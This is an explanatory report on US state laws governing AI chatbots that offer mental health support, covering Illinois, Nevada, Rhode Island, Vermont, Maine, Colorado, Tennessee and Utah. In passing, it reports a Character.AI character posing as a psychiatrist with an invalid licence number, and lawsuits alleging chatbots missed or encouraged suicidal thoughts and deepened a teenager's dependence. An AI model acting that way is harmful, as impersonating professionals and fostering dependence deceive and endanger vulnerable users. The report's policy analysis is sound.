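# How governments regulate AI that offers mental health support

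## What kinds of AI offer mental health support, and which laws reach them?

AI mental health support is the use of conversational software to comfort people, coach them through distress or treat a mental health condition. Companies design some of this software for that purpose, but people more often talk about a break-up or a bad night with a chatbot they already use for work or school. No single law covers all of it. A licensing board, a medical-device regulator, a consumer-protection office and a court hearing a damages claim may each have authority over the same conversation, and each applies a different test. Several US states also require a licensed person to stay involved. This requirement may keep users from becoming dependent on the software, or it may do little more than determine who is responsible when something goes wrong.

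### Five kinds of product

General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, are designed for any kind of conversation, and many people also use them for emotional support. Companion chatbots meet social needs by keeping up a human-like relationship across many conversations. Well-known examples are Replika and Character.AI, where users talk with invented characters.

A wellness product is software that its maker sells to promote general well-being, without claiming that it diagnoses or treats a condition. It can be hard to tell which products belong in this category. Earkick, an app built around a cartoon panda, at first avoided the word "therapist". Its makers adopted therapy terms after users put them in reviews, because the terms helped people find the app in searches, then dropped them in September 2025 (Shastri, 2025, *People are talking to this AI startup's cartoon panda*).

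Makers of treatment software do claim to relieve conditions such as depression, but little of this software has reached the public. In a randomised trial of Therabot, from a team at Dartmouth College, people with anxiety, depression or eating disorders who used the app had meaningfully lower symptoms after eight weeks than those who did not. A human monitored every exchange, and the app was still in testing in late 2025. In over 120 countries, Woebot delivered cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured treatment that trains people to test and change unhelpful thoughts. It closed while seeking approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) (Cooper, Guridi and colleagues, 2026, *Framing Responsible Design of AI for Mental Well-Being*). Megan Coder, of the Society for Digital Mental Health, noted in a 2026 presentation that the FDA had cleared no generative AI device for mental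 health.

Clinicians' AI tools range from software that drafts session notes to chatbots that clients use between appointments. Grow Therapy, a US company that connects patients with more than 25,000 licensed clinicians, supplies one such chatbot.

### How many people use them, and why

Surveys disagree on how many people use AI for mental health support, mostly because their questions differ. KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults in February and March and found that 16% had used AI in the past year for information or advice about their mental health. Only 9% had talked through personal concerns with it as they might with a companion. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) gives a similar figure, with 10% using chatbots for emotional support or advice. A fair estimate is therefore that about one in ten US adults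 uses AI for support in the ordinary sense.

Higher estimates tend to cover a narrower group or rest on a looser question. Nearly a third of adults who already use generative AI seek mental health help from it, according to Gawel (2026) in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, as do almost half of users in severe distress. Estimates for other countries are less reliable. *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider* puts the figure at 37% of adults in the United Kingdom and 28% of a community sample in Australia, but cautions that robust epidemiological data are not yet available.

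Young people are more likely to use chatbots this way, and the share who do is rising. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 in November 2025 for *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*. They found that 19.2% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, compared with 13.1% in a slightly differently worded survey a year earlier. Among the users in the 2025 survey, 63.3% had told nobody.

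Most surveys use "companion" to describe how people use a chatbot, not a type of product, so figures for companion chatbots need careful reading. Pew found that 4% of adults use chatbots for companionship. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) classes 27% of online adults as "AI companion users", but a person could qualify by using a chatbot for amusement. Of that group, 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months, while 8% (roughly 2% of online adults) had used Character.AI. The often-quoted finding that 72% of US teenagers use AI for companionship also relied on a definition that included ChatGPT, as Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) explains. A law that covers only purpose-built companion apps would miss most of this use.

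None of these surveys counts wellness apps separately. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) offers one small clue. The study recruited people who already used either purpose-built or general chatbots for emotional support, and all 18 participants used general ones. For clinicians' tools, the best number is a company's own. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) reports 352,649 conversations with Grow Therapy's coaching chatbot, and more than half of the company's clinicians have at least one client who uses it.

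A shortage of care explains part of the demand. Vecchione and colleagues cite an average US wait of 48 days for behavioural health services in 2025, and a 2022 survey in which 60% of therapists were taking no new patients. In KFF's poll, 30% of uninsured adults had used AI for mental health advice, compared with 14% of insured adults. But among people who had used AI for any kind of health advice, 65% told KFF that wanting a quick answer was a major reason, while 19% cited the cost of a provider and 18% the lack of a provider or an appointment. More therapists would probably reduce this use without ending it, since few therapists are available in the middle of the night.

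### Four bodies of law

State licensing laws reserve activities such as psychotherapy for people who hold a licence. They were originally aimed at unqualified practitioners, but Illinois and Nevada extended the idea to software in 2025. Older statutes may also cover software. Pennsylvania relied on existing law in May 2026 when it sued Character.AI for the unlicensed practice of medicine after a character named "Emilie" posed as a psychiatrist and gave an invalid licence number, according to *U.S. states are all over the map* (Lopopolo, 2026).

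Whether medical-device law covers a product depends on its intended use (in the EU, intended purpose), meaning what the maker says or shows it is for. The British regulator's guidance, summarised in NCPS's *MHRA issues new guidance for people using mental health apps and technologies*, gives as examples of devices those that claim to diagnose, treat or manage a mental health condition. OpenAI markets ChatGPT Health as a non-diagnostic tool, but Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) argues that such disclaimers are not enough to avoid FDA regulation.

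Consumer and companion-chatbot laws set out what companies must disclose to users and which harms they must protect users from. Utah requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and forbids the sale of users' health details. New York requires companion chatbots to detect signs of self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service.

Liability law decides who pays after harm. Coder writes that the developer, the hospital or clinic that adopted the tool, or the clinician whose decision it influenced could be liable. In her reading, a developer that never marketed its chatbot as clinical may face limited liability even if users rely on it as therapy. Courts have yet to test much of this. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle a Florida case over the suicide of a 14-year-old, so the court will not decide who was liable.

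| Kind of product | Law that reaches it most readily | Where it tends to slip through |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose chatbot | Liability law, general consumer law | Therapy statutes aimed at products sold as therapy |
| Companion chatbot | Companion-chatbot law | Licensing law, unless a character poses as a professional |
| Wellness product | Consumer law | Device law, if the maker claims no treatment |
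| Treatment software | Device law, licensing law | Little; Illinois has no clear route for proving an app safe |
| Clinicians' tool | Licensing law and liability law, through the clinician | Device law, depending on the maker's claims |

Ash, an app from Slingshot AI, shows how a product can move between legal categories without any change to its software. Pennic (2025), in *Slingshot AI Launches Ash*, reported its July 2025 debut under the headline "The First AI Designed for Therapy". That wording offers therapy, which licensing law in Illinois and Nevada forbids software to do. It also comes close to a claim of treatment, which would bring in device law. Slingshot blocked users in Illinois. In slides on the FDA's website, the company instead calls Ash a "consumer wellbeing app" and reproduces a notice that it "isn't designed to treat, track or diagnose disorders". Under that description,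 Ash is a wellness product constrained mainly by consumer law.

The new wording may not change how Utah's law treats Ash, because the test is whether a reasonable user would believe the chatbot offers therapy. In August 2026, ClearHealthCosts (2026) still grouped Ash with Therabot and Woebot as specialised mental health chatbots. Slingshot withdrew the app in Britain in January 2026 after months of talks with regulators, and its chief executive told users that there was no clear regulatory pathway for such products. In Slingshot's own survey, 27% of the users it asked then turned to general-purpose AI and 26% to no support at all. The company has an interest in that result, but it fits the pattern of use above, in which the products that are easiest to regulate are not the ones most people use.

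### Three things called human oversight

In some arrangements, a person does the work with help from AI. For example, a therapist conducts the session and software drafts the notes. In others, a person approves each AI output, as when a clinician signs off on a treatment plan that AI drafted. In still others, a person or company is responsible for the result, whether or not anyone reviewed it beforehand.

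Rules that require a person to do the work or approve the output keep a human in the loop, because an AI output can't take effect until a person acts or approves it. A rule that makes a person answer for the result assigns responsibility but still allows a chatbot that nobody monitors. Illinois uses more than one of these rules. It bars AI from holding a therapy conversation but allows it to draft a treatment plan that a licensed professional then approves.

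Companies increasingly propose a "human on the loop", where AI acts on its own while people monitor alerts and samples and can step in. Grow Therapy's coach works this way. One model writes the reply while another screens the client's message for danger. If the screening model finds a serious concern, the system pauses the conversation, displays crisis resources and alerts the treating therapist. Clinicians also review some conversations, chosen partly by automated scores and partly at random. Scult and colleagues present this as safer than having clinicians review every output, but three of the five work for Grow Therapy and their paper does not compare the two approaches.

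Under an approval rule, a client who writes at night waits for a reply until a clinician is available to approve it. With a human on the loop, the client gets a reply at once, but the therapist may never read it. A rule that only makes a clinician responsible for the chatbot requires neither arrangement, though it gives the clinician a reason to check the chatbot or switch it off.

### Dependence

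Dependence means continued use that the person struggles to limit, or that displaces other people, other coping methods or needed care. Frequent use alone does not show dependence. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026) found that 4% of adults use chatbots almost constantly, many of them presumably for work. Someone who writes to a chatbot only once a week, however, may have given up a therapist to do so. Fondness is also a weak sign, since people might be just as fond of a diary. Among companion users studied by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, 24% would miss talking to AI about personal matters "a lot".

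Displacement is the harder half of the definition to apply, because a chatbot can displace only support that a person would otherwise have had. Several of Vecchione and colleagues' participants had stopped therapy because of its cost before they began relying on a chatbot, and Vecchione and colleagues warn that apparent overreliance may reflect the failure of other support. In KFF's data, only 42% of people who used AI for mental health advice later followed up with a mental health professional, but nobody knows how many of the rest would have seen one otherwise.

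Acute harm happens in a single episode, for instance when a user discloses suicidal thoughts and the chatbot misses or encourages them. A crisis referral addresses that episode but does little about reliance that builds over weeks, which Vecchione and colleagues argue existing safety frameworks largely miss. One person can experience both harms. A Colorado lawsuit over the death of a 13-year-old alleges that her dependence on a chatbot deepened her isolation and that the chatbot failed to direct her to crisis help.

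### The example app

We can compare the rules using a hypothetical app whose chatbot leads CBT exercises and offers comfort at night. Version A is marketed as a wellness coach, essentially as Ash is now. Version B is marketed as an AI therapist, as Ash was at launch. A clinic gives version C to its clients to use between sessions, much as Grow Therapy's clinicians do.

All three versions use the same software. Version A is initially subject to consumer law, version B is subject to licensing and device law from the start, and version C involves a clinician whose own licence may be at risk. A user who opens the app every night, has tried to stop and cannot, and no longer calls her sister would be dependent on it in all three versions.

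## Which US states reserve therapy for licensed people?

Illinois, Rhode Island, Vermont and Maine prohibit companies from offering therapy to the public unless a recognised professional provides it. Nevada's law has much the same effect, but it depends on how a company programs and describes its software. Colorado mainly limits what therapists may do with AI, while Tennessee and Idaho regulate only what companies claim. All eight laws date from 2025 or 2026. Several legislatures reused Illinois's wording, and many of the differences between states come from small changes they made to it.

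### What Illinois forbids and allows

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, Public Act 104-0054, took effect on August 1, 2025. Legislators passed it almost unanimously, partly because of news stories about therapy chatbots that gave clients inaccurate and sometimes harmful recommendations, according to Mondaq's *New Illinois law restricts use of AI in mental health therapy*.

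Illinois's main ban prohibits any person or company from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. The ban expressly includes therapy through internet-based AI. The act defines therapy as services provided to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental or behavioural health. This definition is broad, since services such as a running club might also improve someone's mental health.

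A separate clause binds licensed professionals. They may not allow AI to:

1. make independent therapeutic decisions;
2. hold any form of therapeutic communication directly with clients;
3. generate therapeutic recommendations or treatment plans unless the professional reviews and approves them;
4. detect emotions or mental states.

Only the rule on recommendations and treatment plans depends on a therapist's approval. A therapist breaks the ban on direct communication if a chatbot talks with a client on its own, even if the therapist reads every transcript the next morning. It is less clear whether a therapist may approve and send a message that AI drafted, since the AI doesn't then interact with the client directly. But the act also limits clinicians to using AI for support tasks that involve no therapeutic communication, and drafting such a message probably doesn't qualify.

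Therapeutic communication includes offering reassurance or empathy to someone in distress and giving feedback meant to encourage psychological growth. A chatbot therefore can't avoid the ban by comforting people without diagnosing them.

The ban on detecting emotions has no exception for safety. An Illinois professional who used a model that screens for danger, like the one in Grow Therapy's coach, would arguably be letting AI detect a mental state. Read strictly, the clause forbids a feature that most people would want a mental health chatbot to have. Clinicians may use AI to analyse anonymised data for trends, subject to their review, but anonymised data can't show which client is in danger.

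The act allows two kinds of help from AI. Administrative support includes scheduling, billing and drafting messages about logistics. Supplementary support includes keeping records and therapy notes, analysing anonymised data, and finding outside resources or referrals for a client. In both, the professional keeps full responsibility for everything the system does. The definition of administrative support contains a drafting error. It covers only tasks that "do not involve communication" but lists drafting communications among them. Rhode Island and Colorado fixed this by writing "therapeutic communication" instead.

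Before using AI in supplementary support for a recorded or transcribed session, the professional must tell the client in writing that AI will be used and for what purpose, and must get written consent, which the client can revoke. Accepting general terms of use or closing a pop-up doesn't count as consent. A client also can't consent to counselling by a chatbot, because consent applies only to the support tasks that the act already allows.

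The act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and publicly available self-help or educational material that doesn't purport to offer therapy. Software could qualify only as self-help, because the act defines peer support as provided by people with lived experience and religious counselling as provided by clergy and other religious leaders.

The Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can investigate suspected violations and, after a hearing, impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm and the circumstances. The act doesn't define what counts as one violation, so an advertisement that a thousand people see could be one violation or a thousand. The act also doesn't give clients their own right to sue.

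### Where the Illinois text is unclear

The definition of therapeutic communication covers only communication "in a clinical or professional setting". If "setting" means a place, the ban on direct communication doesn't cover a client who uses a clinic's chatbot at home, but it does if "setting" means a professional relationship. The second reading makes more sense, because clinicians already treat people at home by phone and video. The main ban on offering therapy doesn't contain the phrase, so a company selling directly to the public can't escape that ban by pointing out that its users are at home.

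The act's list of licensed professionals includes psychologists, social workers, counsellors, music therapists and advanced practice psychiatric nurses, but its closing catch-all leaves out physicians. Since the four limits bind only licensed professionals, a psychiatrist could apparently let a chatbot counsel patients when a psychologist in the same clinic could not. Yet the main ban allows only licensed professionals to conduct therapy. Taken literally, it would stop psychiatrists from offering psychotherapy at all, with or without AI. The legislature can hardly have meant that. It more likely meant to leave doctors to medical licensing law, but no clause in the act establishes this.

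The act has no clear rule on general-purpose chatbots, but they are probably outside it. Its definition of therapy depends on what a service is provided to do, and the maker of a general chatbot doesn't provide it to treat or improve anyone's mental health. That defence weakens if the company promotes the chatbot as help through hard times. The self-help exemption may not cover such a chatbot, because "materials and educational resources" describes a workbook better than a conversation. If general-purpose chatbots are outside the act, it doesn't cover most of the use recorded in the surveys above.

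Illinois makes no exception for products that the FDA has cleared. Even if the agency cleared a chatbot to treat depression, a company couldn't offer it to the public there unless a licensed professional conducted the therapy, and that professional couldn't let the chatbot talk with the client.

Researchers have a similar problem. A clinical trial may not count as offering therapy "to the public", but a psychologist running one would still be allowing AI to communicate therapeutically with clients. Having humans monitor every exchange, as in the Therabot trial, would not be a defence.

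HB 5003, the Illinois General Assembly's *An Act concerning regulation*, proposed a narrow exemption for this kind of work. Only academic medical centres with a hospital licence and an affiliation to a medical school or university could use it, so a start-up would need such a centre to run or supervise its trial. An ethics board would have to approve the study, and the AI would have to supplement licensed professionals' care, not replace it. The system would also need real-time monitoring for crises and therapeutic errors, with licensed professionals available to intervene. In this report's terms, that is a human on the loop, which the act now in force doesn't accept.

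The bill would have set up a public register of trials and required annual reports on adverse events. A centre that passed off a commercial service as research would have lost the exemption for at least two years. The exemption was due to expire on January 1, 2030. *State laws on AI therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a tracker from October 2026, cites only the original act for Illinois, which suggests but does not prove that HB 5003 had not become law.

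### What companies may offer in the other states

Nevada's AB 406 came into force on July 1, 2025, a month before the Illinois act. According to Moen, who writes for the maker of a mental health app, it bars AI providers from stating or implying that their system is a therapist, counsellor, psychiatrist or doctor. It also bars them from offering a system "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it. This test is clearer than the Illinois definition on general-purpose chatbots, because their makers program them for every kind of conversation rather than specifically for therapy. Wellness apps have less protection, because renaming a product does not remove the CBT exercises programmed into it. AB 406 also stops schools from using AI as a counsellor, psychologist or social worker.

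Rhode Island's S 2197, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026), took effect on June 22, 2026. Its ban on offering therapy nearly copies Illinois's, but it defines therapy only as services provided to diagnose or treat. It omits Illinois's word "improve", which leaves more room for wellness products. Some summaries give the wrong start date. Nixon Peabody's *Rhode Island joins the wave of states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026) explains that the governor signed three AI bills that month, and that the January 1, 2027 date applies to the one on companion chatbots.

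Vermont's H.816, the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026), reserves therapy for people who work in mental health, whether or not they hold a licence. It bans corporations and other entities from offering mental health services unless a mental health professional provides them. Under the act, mental health professionals include physicians, peer support providers and unlicensed psychotherapists. The act took effect when the governor signed it on June 17, 2026.

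Vermont's definition of mental health services may also be narrower than it looks. It covers services delivered "through therapeutic communications and therapeutic decisions", and a therapeutic decision is the final determination about diagnosis or care. A chatbot that comforts people but never diagnoses them or chooses a treatment meets only the first requirement. A court might not require both, given that the act's stated purpose is to prevent psychological harm, including suicide.

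Maine's governor signed LD 2082, the Maine Legislature's *An Act to Regulate the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on April 13, 2026. The law follows Illinois in forbidding anyone to provide or advertise therapy to the public, through AI or otherwise, unless a licensed professional provides it. It very probably took effect on July 29, the date the Maine Hospital Association's *Legislative Wrap Up* (2026) gives for all non-emergency laws of that session. The law firm Orrick lists July 14, but the Maine Legislature's *Disposition of bills and summaries of all laws enacted or finally passed* (2026), which marks emergency laws, does not mark LD 2082 as one.

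Colorado legislators considered a similar ban and dropped it. The bill as first put before the Colorado General Assembly (2026) would have made it unlawful for any person or company to offer psychotherapy unless a regulated professional provided it. The enacted version of HB26-1195, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Restrictions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Relating to Psychotherapy Services* (2026), prohibits companies from presenting an AI system as providing psychotherapy or as equivalent to a licensed therapist, and from suggesting that users' data has the kind of protection that a therapist's confidentiality gives. These rules cover the system's outputs as well as its advertising, so a company could break them if its chatbot tells a user that it is a therapist.

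A company can sell an emotional support chatbot directly to the public without breaking the Colorado act if it is careful about what it claims, although Colorado's older licensing statutes may still apply. Colorado House Democrats described the act more broadly, as a guarantee that a licensed human delivers psychotherapy. That is roughly true for therapists' own practices.

### When a clinician may let AI talk to a client

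Illinois never allows AI to provide therapy, and by Orrick's account neither does Maine. Orrick lists the same limits in Maine as in Illinois on AI's role in decisions, communication and treatment plans, but no ban on detecting emotions. Nevada bars clinicians from using AI in direct care but, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots*, lets them use it for administrative tasks such as transcription.

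In Colorado, a therapist may let AI communicate with a client only when the therapist, client and AI all interact in real time. The law expressly excludes reviewing the conversation afterwards as an alternative. This is the strictest requirement for human oversight in any of these laws, because the therapist has to take part in the conversation. As in Illinois, AI may draft a treatment plan that the therapist then approves. Unlike Illinois, Colorado allows AI to collect mood ratings, symptom counts and sleep data, and doesn't ban it from detecting emotions.

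Colorado makes a large exception to its limits for tools that a therapist uses or recommends for self-help, therapeutic homework, coaching, mood monitoring, safety planning or similar purposes. The tool must not diagnose or treat a disorder, and must clearly disclose that it isn't a substitute for clinical care. Much of what a chatbot does between appointments could fit these purposes. The effect of the real-time rule will depend on how strictly the licensing boards interpret "treat".

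Rhode Island allows AI to communicate therapeutically with a client inside an established care relationship if the client consents. The professional remains responsible for clinical judgement and for "reasonable therapeutic oversight" of the client's use of the system, but not for the vendor's design, algorithms or outputs. Illinois law is nearly the opposite on this point, because it forbids such communication outright and makes the clinician fully responsible for any AI use it allows. Moen describes Rhode Island as copying Illinois "almost word for word", which is true of the ban on companies but not of these rules.

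Rhode Island's act is also the only one of these to mention dependency in its rules on AI. If a session is recorded or transcribed, a professional who wants to use AI "designed to simulate emotional attachment, bonding, or dependency" must first inform the client in writing and get consent, but the clause doesn't forbid such a design. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Legislation enacted to provide safety guidelines for AI chatbots* (2026) quotes a social services agency's warning about "over-dependence on AI", but that warning was about clinicians who let software guide their treatment decisions.

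Vermont comes closest to simply requiring a professional's approval. A mental health professional there may use AI tools that comply with federal health privacy law if the professional "reviews and approves any mental health services". The act doesn't make clear whether this means approving each message before the client sees it, reading transcripts later or approving the programme once. Approving each message would make a night-time chatbot impractical, while a single approval would let it run unmonitored. By January 15, 2027, the state's AI advisory council must report to legislators on professionals' use of AI, and it could recommend a clearer rule.

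### Exceptions for research and federally authorised products

All four of the 2026 laws that restrict clinicians make an exception for research, but Illinois's law does not. Colorado and Vermont require an ethics board to review the study, and Rhode Island also requires the study to follow federal rules on patient consent or the removal of identifying data. Maine exempts AI used solely within a research project that complies with federal protections for human subjects.

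Rhode Island's act doesn't apply to tools that the FDA has reviewed and cleared. Vermont allows clinicians to use a federally authorised product if they prescribe or recommend it. Maine exempts AI that the US Department of Health and Human Services or its Medicare and Medicaid agency has authorised, according to Orrick.

Colorado's exception seems self-defeating. It covers tools that the FDA has cleared, or has chosen not to regulate actively, for uses that include behavioural health interventions, but only if the tools do not diagnose or treat mental health disorders. A chatbot that the FDA had cleared to treat depression would fail that condition, so the exception mainly helps products that already qualify as wellness tools. The FDA had cleared no generative AI device for mental health when Coder gave her presentation in 2026, so none of these clauses has had much effect yet.

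### Laws that regulate only claims

Tennessee's SB 1580, in force since July 1, 2026, bars companies from advertising or representing that an AI system is, or can act as, a qualified mental health professional. Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, and individuals can sue under the state's consumer protection act, according to Moen. Idaho enacted a law with the same target in the same week of spring 2026 as Tennessee, MultiState reported. Unlike Illinois's law, neither reserves therapy for licensed people, so a company can still offer the same conversations if it doesn't present the AI as a qualified mental health professional.

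| State | Who must comply | What the law bans | Penalty | Enforcer | In force since |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Anyone offering therapy; licensees, except physicians | Therapy that no licensee conducts; four uses of AI by licensees | Up to $10,000 per violation | Department of Financial and Professional Regulation | August 1, 2025 |
| Nevada | AI providers, schools, clinicians | Posing as a professional; systems programmed to give care; AI in direct care | Up to $15,000 per violation | Division of Public and Behavioral Health | July 1, 2025 |
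| Rhode Island | Anyone offering therapy; licensees | Therapy that no licensee conducts; AI communication outside a care relationship | No sum for breaking the therapy ban | Executive Office of Health and Human Services | June 22, 2026 |
| Vermont | Companies; mental health professionals | Services that no professional provides; AI services without a professional's approval | Consumer Protection Act remedies; professional discipline | Attorney General, private parties, licensing authorities | June 17, 2026 |
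| Maine | Anyone offering therapy; licensees | Therapy that no licensee provides; AI communication with clients | Unfair Trade Practices Act remedies; professional discipline | Courts, licensing boards | July 29, 2026 |
| Colorado | Therapists; companies, for claims only | AI communication without a therapist present; claims to provide psychotherapy | Professional discipline; consumer protection law | Licensing boards; consumer protection authorities | August 12, 2026 |
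| Tennessee | Companies that develop or deploy AI | Claims that AI is a qualified professional | $5,000 per violation | Consumer Protection Act, including private suits | July 1, 2026 |

Nevada has the largest fine, but Vermont's act may worry companies more because it lets users sue. The Maine Legislature's fiscal note on LD 2082 also accounted for a small number of possible new civil suits. Enforcement is weakest in Rhode Island, where the health office can investigate violations and write rules, but the act applies penalties only to breaches of confidentiality.

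### Why published counts of "bans" differ

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) lists the same seven and says Colorado's law prohibits AI therapy chatbots, a description that is more accurate for the bill as introduced than for the act that passed. Moen counts six states with laws aimed at AI therapy or mental health chatbots, including Utah, which permits and regulates them. Moen omits Maine and Colorado, perhaps because the tracker includes only laws that could be read in an official text. An April 2026 map from MultiState shows five states, including Idaho and Utah, but it predates the laws in Colorado, Rhode Island and Vermont.

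Some of the gap comes from timing, and some from treating a ban on claims as a ban on the service. If bans on claims count, it is hard to decide which laws to leave out. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026) reported that Nebraska's LB 525, a general law on conversational AI, also prohibits a service from representing itself as designed to provide professional mental health care. None of the lists above includes it.

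A stricter count includes only states whose laws stop companies from providing AI therapy, whatever the companies call it. There are five: Illinois, Nevada, Rhode Island, Vermont and Maine. These laws restrict sellers and clinicians but don't penalise users, so people are still free to confide in ChatGPT.

### The example app under these laws

The company that sells Version B as an AI therapist can't lawfully offer it in the five states on the stricter count. In Colorado, Tennessee and Idaho, the company breaks the law only by calling the software a therapist, and it could sell the same software once it had removed that claim from the marketing and from anything the chatbot tells users.

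Whether version A, the wellness coach, is lawful depends on the state. Colorado's rules on claims don't apply to it if it discloses that it is no substitute for clinical care and doesn't treat a disorder. It is probably lawful in Rhode Island, since its maker offers no diagnosis or treatment, and in Vermont, if it makes no clinical decisions. Illinois is harder to predict because of the word "improve" in its law, although the company could argue that the app is self-help. Nevada is the riskiest state, because the app is programmed to lead CBT exercises and a regulator could compare that with what a therapist does.

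In Illinois, a psychologist who gives a client version C, which a clinic supplies between sessions, breaks the law even if she reads every conversation. Oddly, the same client may be able to download version A, which has the same chatbot and no psychologist. Nevada and Maine also appear to rule out version C. Vermont would allow it if the clinician reviewed and approved the services, though it is not yet clear what that requires. In Colorado, the clinic would have to limit it to homework, coaching and similar tasks, and the comfort it offers at night would be the part most open to challenge.

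Rhode Island would allow version C with the client's consent, and its rule is most relevant to the user who opens the app every night and no longer calls her sister. Her therapist must oversee her use of the system, not just check the chatbot's replies for mistakes. A therapist doing this properly ought to notice nightly use over several months.

If the same woman used version A by herself, her therapist would have no duty to monitor her safety with it until she mentioned the app. Many people never do, as McBain and colleagues' survey of young users showed.

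## Why did Utah and California take other routes?

Utah lets companies offer mental health chatbots directly to the public if they meet conditions that its consumer protection office enforces. California's legislature voted almost unanimously for a law closer to Illinois's, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2026. That leaves California with a narrower rule against AI that poses as a licensed professional.

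### What Utah requires of a mental health chatbot

Utah's HB 452, *Artificial Intelligence Amendments*, took effect on May 7, 2025. It covers generative AI that holds conversations like those a person would have in confidence with a licensed therapist. The act applies only if the company claims, or a reasonable person would believe, that the chatbot can provide therapy or help someone manage or treat a mental health condition. It does not cover software that only plays scripted material, such as guided meditations.

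Because the test includes what users reasonably believe, a disclaimer may not be enough to keep a chatbot outside the act. The act doesn't exclude general-purpose chatbots. Their makers could argue that a general conversation is nothing like a therapy session, but roughly one in ten US adults already uses chatbots for support, so it isn't unusual to believe they can help.

The chatbot must clearly disclose that it is AI and not a human before someone first uses it, when they return after seven days away, and whenever they ask. This schedule works for occasional visitors, but someone who opens the app every night may see the notice only once.

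A company may not sell users' identifiable health information or anything they type, or share either with third parties. The act allows a company to pass health information to a healthcare provider with the user's consent, to the user's health plan at the user's request, and to contractors that the chatbot needs to function. These exceptions don't mention other user input, but an app built on another company's model has to send that company every message, including those unrelated to health. A regulator would probably treat the whole conversation as health information.

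If the chatbot advertises a product during a conversation, it must label the advertisement and disclose any sponsorship. The company can't use what people type to choose which products to advertise or how to present them, but it may use their messages to decide whether to show an advertisement for the chatbot itself. So an app could arguably wait until a user sounds lonely before offering her its paid plan, as long as it labelled the offer and didn't tailor it to her.

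Utah's Division of Consumer Protection can fine a company up to $2,500 per violation, a quarter of the Illinois maximum. It can also go to court, where a judge may order the company to give up money it made by breaking the law. Violating a court or administrative order can cost another $5,000 each time. The act doesn't give users a right to sue.

### The defence for companies that file a safety policy

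HB 452 gives a legal defence to companies that adopt clinical safeguards, rather than requiring the safeguards directly. Utah's general licensing law penalises unlawful and unprofessional conduct, including practising a licensed profession without a licence. If the state accuses a chatbot company under those provisions, the company can defend itself by proving that it had filed a written safety policy with the state and was following all of it at the time. It must also keep records of its models and training data, its handling of user data, and its work on accuracy, fairness and safety.

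The policy must state what the chatbot is for and what it can and can't do. It must also describe how the company:

1. involves licensed mental health therapists in development and review;
2. develops and monitors the chatbot in line with clinical best practice;
3. tests, before release and regularly afterwards, that its output poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed therapist;
4. identifies foreseeable adverse outcomes and harmful interactions, and acts to prevent or reduce them;
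5. lets users report harmful interactions;
6. responds to risks of harm to users or others, and in real time to acute risks of physical harm;
7. arranges regular, objective reviews of safety, accuracy and efficacy;
8. gives instructions for safe use and makes sure users understand that they are talking to AI, what it is for and where its limits lie;
9. puts users' mental health and safety ahead of engagement metrics or profit;
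10. prevents discriminatory treatment;
11. follows federal health privacy and security rules, as a healthcare provider would, along with Utah's rules on data, advertising and disclosure.

The act never mentions dependence. Its closest requirement concerns engagement metrics, since a company that measures success by time spent in the app has a reason to encourage heavy use. The state could also argue that dependence is a foreseeable adverse outcome, which would oblige a company to address it. But the act does not require a company to measure how often people use the chatbot or what they have given up for it.

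*Governing AI for Mental Health*, a scholarly critique of the state laws, argues that this arrangement makes the clinical safeguards voluntary. It also notes that the act doesn't define meaningful involvement by clinicians, so a developer could meet that requirement with very little input from them. The criticism is fair, and the incentive to file also depends on how a company markets its product. The defence is most useful to a company that calls its product an AI therapist and fears a charge of unlicensed practice. A company selling the same software as a wellness coach has less reason to file because it has less to fear from licensing law.

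The defence doesn't protect a company from HB 452's own fines, and it doesn't answer an injured user's negligence claim.

### What Utah's AI office learned

Utah created its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024, and the office chose mental health as its first subject. According to the office's *Policy Work*, people were already using chatbots at hours and prices that no clinic could match, but no rule required a chatbot to disclose that it wasn't a person or limited what companies did with the private things users told it.

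Companies told the office more about their hopes for AI than about proven results. In Route Fifty's *As AI in mental health evolves, one states wants to regulate it* (2024), the office's director, Zachary Boyd, said that businesses expected AI to be a cheaper and less intimidating way to get help, though the specifics were unclear. He thought the best companies trained their systems for narrow work, such as prevention or a few assessment tasks. HB 452 barely reflects that view. It requires companies that want the defence to state the chatbot's purpose, but it doesn't limit how broad that purpose can be.

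The office first proposed giving companies more legal protection in return for stricter requirements. In slides for legislators, Boyd suggested a safe harbour covering unlicensed-practice laws and certain negligence claims. Companies might have had to provide human oversight until they had established safety, and to undergo third-party audits. The act that passed gives companies less protection, but it doesn't require the period of human oversight and it accepts internal audits.

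The office also consulted clinicians, academics, people living with mental illness and parents of affected children. Their views diverged, according to the SCI Institute's *Utah Charts a New Path for Regulating Mental Health AI*, which summarises a commentary by Boyd and the psychiatrist Nina de Lacy. Clinicians stressed harm and professional risk, while people with lived experience more often described access and empowerment. Everyday users were enthusiastic but uneasy about emotional dependence on AI. Although the state had heard this concern, the legislature passed an act that doesn't address dependence by name.

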